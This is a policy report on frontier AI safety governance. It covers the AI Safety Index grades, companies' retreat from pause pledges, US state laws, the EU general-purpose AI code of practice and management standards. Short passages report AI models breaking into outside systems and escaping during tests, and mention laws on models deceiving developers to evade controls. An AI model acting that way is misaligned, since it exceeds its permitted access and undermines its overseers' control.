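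The scores also don't measure what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and xAI dropped the thresholds from the final version a month after the model's release. Conversely, a company with good internal practices but a short document could score lower than it deserves.

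### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index looks beyond documents, and its Summer 2026 edition covers nine developers. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from sources such as company publications, test results, press reports and the survey described earlier. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

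| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | no |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | no |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | no |
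| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | no |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. It rounds the other scores down, so the C is more consistent with its grading. OpenAI scored 0.02 points below a C+, and xAI scored 0.05 points below a D-.

The index is not neutral. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and chose both the indicators and the reviewers. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but a careful developer might have good reasons to oppose that call. The reviewers each decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

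The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering earns a company credit on one indicator and lets it present practices it has not published. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to describe their whistleblower protection policies. But answering did not help every company much. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not reply.

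The SaferAI study and the index also overlap, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own reviewers decided the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on frameworks in both, but the overlap makes this weaker confirmation than two fully separate studies would provide. The two assessments disagree about Meta, which scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study because its promises on risk modelling and monitoring were more explicit. The index places Google DeepMind well ahead.

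The changes since winter 2025 are difficult to interpret, partly because the Future of Life Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after failing for the first time to answer the survey. Its F for current harms also reflects real events, since reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. In winter the institute had credited xAI and Meta with meaningful steps towards structured frameworks, although it thought Meta had set the trigger for its safeguards too high.

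### Money and grades

The top three companies in the index all have a lot of money and computing power, while DeepSeek and Mistral, at the bottom, have much less, which suggests that resources help. But scores vary widely among the five large American developers. Meta's AI laboratory had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its score is half of Anthropic's. xAI had about half as much computing power as Anthropic and still scored lower than Z.ai, which has a small safety team.

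Many of the gaps at Meta and xAI would take few resources to close. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model. Meta's framework gives the board no power over such decisions, and the company enforces an agreement that stops a former director from criticising it. A company does not need a large safety team to write down who can stop a release. Unwillingness explains these gaps better than a lack of capacity does.

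Meta's improvement suggests the same thing. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and carrying out more internal and external evaluations. It was already one of the richest companies in the index, so a sudden increase in resources is unlikely to explain the rise.

Even the wealthy companies did little of the most demanding safety work. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Such a trial tests whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task by comparing people who have access to it with people who do not. Almost none of the companies had a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. A small firm might be unable to afford these trials and reviews, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for them.

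### The retreat from pause pledges

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model is the most expensive part of a safety framework, because a company that keeps the promise may lose customers to a competitor that continues. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, describing it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Reviewers for the index found that Anthropic would now only consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. According to METR, the company has since revised the policy several more times, reaching version 3.4.

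Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had reached the same level of capability. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind made a similar change between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which now lets it consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The index's reviewers concluded that Meta, too, had backed away from its earlier promise.

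The companies mainly argue that a developer that stops alone may achieve little. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others continue with weaker safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. The chief executive of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause.

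Critics reply that every company can use this argument, so no company ever has to stop. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute also complains that the proposals for a joint pause do not specify what would trigger or end it, or who would decide. In the institute's summary, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

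If four competitors already sell a model that can help with a cyber attack, a fifth company does little to protect the public by withholding its own. But if all five reason this way before any of them has released such a model, each may go ahead because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may need some way to coordinate. A voluntary framework written by a single company cannot provide that coordination.

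Thresholds that depend on what competitors' models can already do also favour developers behind the frontier. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. A company that releases its models six months after the leaders would hardly ever meet that condition, however dangerous the models were. Its thresholds could therefore look strict but never require it to act, regardless of how much it could spend on safety.

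The Seoul text requires companies to publish their reasons when they change their approach. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic gave extensive reasons for version 3.0, but they found no clear justification for several changes by Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind had once given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, but later referred only to "historical rates". xAI had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but later said only that it may give them access to more information. Either company's internal practices may be better than its new wording suggests, but outsiders now have fewer specific commitments to check them against.

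### From frameworks to state law

Some American states have started to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. For OpenAI, whose annual revenue is over $40 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.003% of that revenue.

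A company that writes its own framework can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Having two documents may make compliance easier, but it also allows a company to keep its more ambitious promises out of the one that regulators enforce.

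The rules on reporting incidents leave developers less freedom. California's law and New York's RAISE Act both define critical safety incidents to include the theft of model weights or a loss of control, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, so these laws create a duty that one of the richest developers had not taken on voluntarily. The institute lists Illinois's SB 315 as a third state law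 on frontier AI.

California's law applies only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of that size would take 10,000 of them more than nine months. A developer with thirty employees is unlikely to approach that scale. A developer must publish a framework only if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amended law uses the same revenue threshold.

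In California, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework, but it still has to report critical incidents. This is a sensible way to divide the burden, since it removes some of the paperwork while the state still learns about the most serious events. The exemption is still a risk if a smaller developer's model is dangerous.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are well above the $500 million revenue threshold, and xAI is too now that SpaceX owns it. All five had published frameworks before the laws required them to. Mistral promised a framework in Seoul but never published one. Its revenue was running at $400 million a year in early 2026, and if its revenue for a full year stays below the threshold, neither state will require it to write a framework.

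## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

California and New York built their laws on safety frameworks that companies had already begun to publish. The European Union instead adopted binding duties first, in its AI Act, and then had independent experts write a voluntary code that shows companies how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025. A developer can decline to sign the code but must still meet the duties if it offers its models in the EU.

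### Binding duties and a voluntary way to meet them

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for all these developers. They must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

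Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. They must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model.

The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the thresholds as 10²³ computing operations for the general duties and 10²⁵ for systemic risk. At the H100 speed assumed for California's threshold, 100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a month, so it covers quite small developers. The higher threshold, which is a tenth of California's, would take 1,000 chips about nine and a half months.

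The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. The European Commission then focuses its supervision on whether the company follows the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission has also promised that if a company cannot carry out every commitment immediately after signing, it will assume good faith and help the company comply. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

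A company that does not sign has to report what it does instead and explain why this is enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code, so even a non-signatory has to study the code. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, knows less about its practices. For a developer with few lawyers, designing an alternative and defending it may well cost more than signing.

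Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law, according to the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a presumption of compliance comes from following a harmonised European standard. *AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm UGGC Avocats, is therefore too generous in telling signatories to expect that presumption. Companies may rely on the code until such a standard exists, but the Commission can still find that what they did was not enough.

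### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to EUbusiness, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

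The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the German-language news report *KI-Angriffe*. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined 75% of it, while a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined at most 3%. The Commission must consider how serious an infringement is and how long it lasted, so it can set a fine well below the maximum. Still, the possible fine is proportionally largest for the companies with the least money to spend on compliance.

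### What the safety chapter asks of a developer

A signatory that trains a model with systemic risk must first write a safety framework. Its management must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think it no longer works.

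The framework must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the next tier and describe the safeguards each tier would require. These requirements are more specific than the Seoul commitments, but companies still choose their own tiers.

Every signatory then has to analyse four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

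The testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, which may mean fine-tuning it or giving it extra tools. Samwald and colleagues suggest that a suitable tester might have a doctorate, have designed a recognised test, or have worked in the field for three years. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Independent external testers must also test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies.

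The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the analysis. These provisions include no exception for dangers that competitors' models already pose, although several companies have written one into their own frameworks. A company could still try to argue for one when it defines which risks it considers acceptable.

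Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or releasing it to vetted users first. They have to withstand deliberate attempts to break them and suit the way the company distributes the model. A filter on users' requests does little if anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

The company must at least protect its models from insiders and from capable criminal hackers. Samwald and colleagues define the outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They list specific protections, such as encrypted storage, background checks and a team that responds to alerts. A company can replace many of these with alternatives that serve the same purpose.

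Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a model report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. It must also include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim version. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

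After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day it learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

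The company must update the Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. A small developer therefore needs somebody who can recognise an incident and write an initial report within two days, and the cost of having that person is largely fixed.

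### The concessions to small companies

The code of practice (Samwald et al.) offers some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and to small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), a newer EU category for firms that have outgrown SME status.

| Provision | What an SME or SMC may do | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (h) | Comply in simplified ways, possibly without some reporting | Only "as proportionate"; the recital names no specific report to drop |
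| Commitment 7 | Write a less detailed model report | Only as far as its size and capacity make this necessary |
| Measure 3.5 | Ask the AI Office for help with monitoring after release, including access for outside evaluators | The Office may help but does not have to |
| Appendix 3.5 | Ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation before release | The Office may help but does not have to |
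| Measure 8.1, oversight | Make one member of its supervisory body primarily responsible, in place of a committee | None beyond size |
| Measure 8.1, monitoring | Give one senior executive the task of supporting and monitoring risk work | Larger firms must choose an executive who does not also run research or products |
| Measure 8.1, assurance | Have its supervisory body review the risk work periodically, in place of an internal audit function | None beyond size |

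The code requires less paperwork and fewer committees from small signatories but keeps the checks on dangerous models. Small signatories still have to write a full framework, test for the same four dangers, meet the same security goal and report incidents by the same deadlines as large ones.

The offer of help with outside evaluation could be worth more than all the other concessions, because specialist testing is expensive. But the AI Office can only provide that help if it has staff and money to spare. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement alone and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Office struggles to supervise the largest developers, it may have little time for this kind of help.

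Other kinds of relief apply to companies of any size. Recital (e) encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure because risk assessment takes a lot of time and money. A small company could save a great deal of both by using another developer's tests, but the recital gives it no right to see them.

One of the two exemptions from outside evaluation in Appendix 3.5 is for a company that fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly contacting those it found. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exemption could help a small firm that evaluators turn down in favour of larger clients. Samwald and colleagues do not say whether it covers a company that finds evaluators but cannot pay them.

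The other case is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
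- It knows of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment and reporting process. It can be another company's model, but only if the developer has all the information it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights. A firm that adapts a downloaded model would have the weights but might lack the other information. The exemption also removes the duty to give outside evaluators free access after release. If it covers every risk, the developer doesn't have to update its model report every six months either. The exemption therefore mainly helps developers, large or small, that release modest improvements.

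A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. This exemption is most likely to benefit developers behind the frontier, by sparing them one of the most expensive parts of the code.

### Whether any developer of a systemic-risk model is small enough

Samwald and colleagues do not define small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) in their glossary. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the Commission's general definitions, so those probably apply. cc.lu's *EU policy note omnibus IV* gives both definitions, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) confirms the staff and turnover limits for an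 SMC.

| Category | Employees | Annual turnover | Or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| SMC | fewer than 750, and not an SME | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

To qualify as an SMC, a company has to meet the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits. Mistral, with 1,000 employees and annualized revenue of $400 million, is too large. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are much larger than Mistral.

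In June 2026, EU legislators provisionally agreed on a separate package of laws that would raise the small mid-cap (SMC) limits to fewer than 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)*. Even if the same limits later applied to the code, Mistral's reported headcount would be slightly too high to qualify.

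It is less clear whether any smaller signatory qualifies for the concessions in the safety chapter, which matter only to a company that is small enough and has a model with systemic risk. Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias have signed, but the Commission's list does not show how large they are or whether any of their models carries systemic risk.

Such a company could exist. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours on the assumption above. If an hour costs €2, the run costs about €14 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. A start-up could raise that from investors without hiring 250 people.

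The size limits are also a rather poor measure of a start-up's means. A developer with 200 employees, €10 million in revenue and €1 billion in the bank would still be an SME, because it has to meet only one of the two financial limits. Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* reproduces the Commission's reasons for its SMC definition. The Commission treats headcount as the main criterion and leaves out the staff and finances of venture capital funds that own part of a company, provided that the funds keep separate accounts and plan to sell their stake. This makes it easier for young companies to raise money, but a very well-funded developer could then write a shorter model report. The drafters partly guard against this by allowing less detail only where size and capacity make it necessary.

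### Who signed

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories on 17 April 2026. By 9 September it listed 21. AI Studio Delta had joined, and eight signatories were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

None of the eight is a well-known model developer, but their absence from the list does not show that the code was too demanding for small firms. The Commission gives no reason for the changes, and it names only signatories that agree to be listed, so a missing name does not prove that a company withdrew. Well-known smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Mistral stayed on the list throughout.

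xAI signed only the safety chapter, and so has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. This is an odd choice for a company trying to save effort, since the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three and the Commission supplies a ready-made form for the transparency chapter. An objection to the content of the other two chapters is a more likely explanation than a lack of staff. Signing also says little about quality here, because xAI received an F in the AI Safety Index.

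Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the code. A lack of resources cannot explain its refusal, because Meta is one of the richest AI developers and much smaller companies signed. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories and must justify its own way of meeting them.

The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on either list. The Commission nevertheless says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed and are implementing the code. The Act probably encouraged them to sign, since a company that refuses still has the same legal duties and faces closer questioning. This also makes it hard to tell how much the code itself changes, because a signatory that improves its testing might have done so under the Act alone.

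### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral is a full signatory, but the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from the company by June 2026. This suggests a breach of the code but does not prove one, because under the code the framework is mainly a document for the regulator.

The code (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to give the AI Office its full safety framework. The signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. It doesn't have to publish a summary if all its models are similarly safe to, or safer than, reference models. Mistral could therefore have given the AI Office a complete framework and published nothing.

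The safety chapter also applies only to models with systemic risk, so if Mistral had no such model in June 2026, it would not yet have needed a framework under the code. The Commission's leniency towards new signatories and the later deadline for older models could matter too.

Mistral's smaller size would not excuse it from writing a framework. The company is too large for the code's size concessions, which don't remove that duty anyway. The code is also not an especially poor fit for a company whose customers run models on their own infrastructure. A signatory has to monitor its model inside products only if it provides those products itself. Otherwise it can collect users' feedback, follow public forums and software repositories, or pay outsiders to report flaws. The security duties for a model also end once its developer publishes the weights.

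Mistral separately promised in Seoul to publish its framework. It has not done so, which breaks that commitment regardless of what it has sent to the AI Office. OpenAI, also a signatory, has been more open. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices match the code. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and only the AI Office can compare it with the full documents.

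Confidentiality protects security plans, but because of it, customers and researchers often cannot tell whether a company is complying in private or doing nothing.

### Whether the burden is fair to small developers

ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, has complained that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are uses of AI in sensitive areas, are disproportionate for small companies. These duties are separate from the code. In *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), ACT welcomes the July 2026 amendments because they extended several simplifications, including shorter technical documentation, from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps (SMCs).

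The same complaint applies to some extent to the safety chapter. Samwald and colleagues repeatedly ask for methods that are at least "state of the art", which they define as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best. A small signatory therefore has to keep up with standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic largely set, and its costs can rise each time one of them develops a better test.

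Under the code, a developer's effort should depend on the risk its model poses. Recital (c) lets a company with a less risky model provide less detailed documentation, and recital (a) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. In recital (f), the drafters also welcome cheaper alternatives that are at least as safe. These provisions help a small developer less if its model is dangerous, as the drafters presumably intended.

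This reply is convincing on testing and security but weaker on internal organisation, where the burden depends more on company size. The drafters made specific allowances there, but a small firm must still work out what counts as "appropriate", often without specialist lawyers.

Official guidance can reduce the work of interpreting the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company, and includes implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. The study covers one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. It appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the code, so early signatories had to interpret this commitment without it.

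### Enforcement so far

The AI Office began using its new powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It also describes the requests as legally binding, whereas Mätzler reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information".

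The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks. Publishing a summary is one of the less demanding duties because it takes much less specialist knowledge than testing a model for biological risks, although a developer may also avoid it for fear of copyright claims.

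Anyone who works with a developer can now report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can file complaints through a separate channel. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. These arrangements could reveal failures that a developer omits from its own reports.

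The most serious cases so far involve two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, later confirmed that it had sent requests for information to both companies and several Chinese firms.

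The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, including Pour Demain, and researchers such as Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the authority to test models itself but needs skilled staff to do so.

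Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion, compared with $1 million in California for one violation of a company's own framework.

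The outcome may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research activities, and the models escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

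## Management standards and guidance for smaller AI developers

The safety chapter of the EU code applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A firm with thirty employees that adapts a downloaded model, or builds a product on another company's model, is more likely to come across a management standard or government guidance. These mainly cover how a firm organises its work, and many apply both to firms that build AI and those that only use it.

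### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework require

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), it applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, whatever its size. To conform, a firm has to:

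- decide which of its products and activities the system covers
- adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society
- choose controls for those risks, and justify leaving out any that the standard lists
- audit itself, have its management review the results, and correct what went wrong.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is free guidance and does not lead to a certificate. It divides risk management into four functions. A firm sets policies and responsibilities ("govern"), works out what a system is for and whom it could harm ("map"), tests for those harms and tracks them ("measure"), and decides which risks to reduce and whether to go ahead with the system ("manage").

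A firm that makes a chatbot for screening job applicants, for example, would put somebody in charge of the chatbot and identify applicants as the people it could harm. The firm would then compare how often the chatbot rejected different groups, and fix or withdraw it if the differences were too large. NIST lets the firm decide what size of difference is acceptable.

### What a certificate shows

A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body. The auditors first examine the firm's documents and then check whether its staff follow them. They return for shorter audits in each of the next two years, and the certificate expires after three years. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for these auditors, meant to ensure they are competent to assess AI companies (ISO/IEC, 2025).

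Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes certification as independent verification that an organisation has effective processes for governing AI. A customer can't tell from this how any particular model behaves. A firm could discover that its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, judge the risk acceptable, record its reasons and still conform to the standard. An auditor can question how the firm reached that judgement, but the standard sets no limit on dangerous answers.

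A company also decides what its management system covers, so a certificate for its cloud platform may not cover every model it sells. AI CERTs, a vendor of AI credentials, names Anthropic as a certificate holder. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show that its certificate did not guarantee its models were under control. They do not prove that Anthropic breached the standard, since a company can follow its procedures and still have such an accident.

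### Who can afford a certificate, and who has one

The price of certification depends on how many days the auditors need. Suppose a small firm buys six days of auditing at €1,500 a day, and an employee who costs €80,000 a year spends half a year preparing. The first year would cost €49,000, or about 2.5% of revenue for a firm that earns €2 million. The employee accounts for over four-fifths of the cost in this example, so a cheaper audit alone might not help much. A firm that already has a certificate for information security can save some of the preparation, because the ISO standards for information security and AI management share a structure.

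Most of the best-known certificate holders are large. AI CERTs also names Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the security company Darktrace, and the call-centre software company Genesys lists its own certification in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. But one of the earliest holders was AI Clearing, a specialist firm that uses AI to track progress on building sites. According to announcements listed in Techopedia's *What is ISO/IEC 42001?*, the certifier SGS gave it its first certificate against the final draft of the standard. Press announcements over-represent companies with press offices, so these examples don't show what share of small firms is certified.

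### Adoption by size in Australia

Australia has survey figures by firm size, though only for organisations that use AI or are introducing it. The research firm Fifth Quadrant collected them for its government-sponsored *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). In April and May 2025, it surveyed 418 people with influence over AI strategy in organisations with at least 20 employees, using a 15-minute online questionnaire.

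Respondents answered questions about 45 practices, such as testing AI systems regularly and assessing their effects on people. An organisation got two points for each practice it had implemented and one for each it planned. Fifth Quadrant converted the points into a score out of 100, giving equal weight to five areas, including fairness and transparency.

| Employees | Respondents | Average score | Scored below 25 | Scored 70 or more |
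|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–99 | 97 | 40 | 22% | 9% |
| 100–249 | 97 | 41 | 18% | 7% |
| 250–999 | 117 | 45 | 13% | 9% |
| 1,000 or more | 107 | 47 | 16% | 21% |

The smallest organisations had implemented 13 of the 45 practices on average, and the largest, those with over 1,000 employees, had implemented 16, a difference of seven percentage points. If a shortage of staff and money were the main obstacle, the largest organisations should have implemented far more than a third of the practices.

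Part of the seven-point gap may come from experience. Among organisations already using AI, 35% of the largest had done so for at least four years, compared with 12% of the smallest, and experienced users scored 12 points higher than newer ones. If experience had the same effect at organisations of every size, it would account for about three of the seven points. Fifth Quadrant suggests that some practices may also be more relevant to large organisations, which would explain part of the gap.

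The scores have a serious weakness because they give credit for practices that an organisation has only planned. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had implemented none of them would score 50, which would put it in the second-highest of Fifth Quadrant's four bands.

About 67% of the organisations use AI systems from outside vendors, while 34% develop their own, and some do both. The 34% may include companies whose main business isn't AI, such as a retailer that built a model to forecast its sales. Fifth Quadrant does not give separate scores for developers and users, so the survey can't show whether small AI developers do better or worse than small firms that buy AI.

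One of the most relevant practices for a firm that buys AI is checking the vendor's claims about a product's performance. Only 21% of all respondents had done so, the lowest figure for any practice. Even if all of them used vendors' systems, they would make up less than a third of the organisations that did. A small firm that lacks the expertise to test a vendor's model can still ask for test results.

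### The replacement of Australia's voluntary standard

The survey also covered Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government released in September 2024. It set out ten "guardrails" for developers and users of AI, on matters such as accountability, testing and human oversight. About a third of respondents said they had it in place, about a third said the same of the ISO standard, and 17% said so of the NIST framework. Fifth Quadrant does not break these answers down by firm size, and respondents could give them without anyone having checked.

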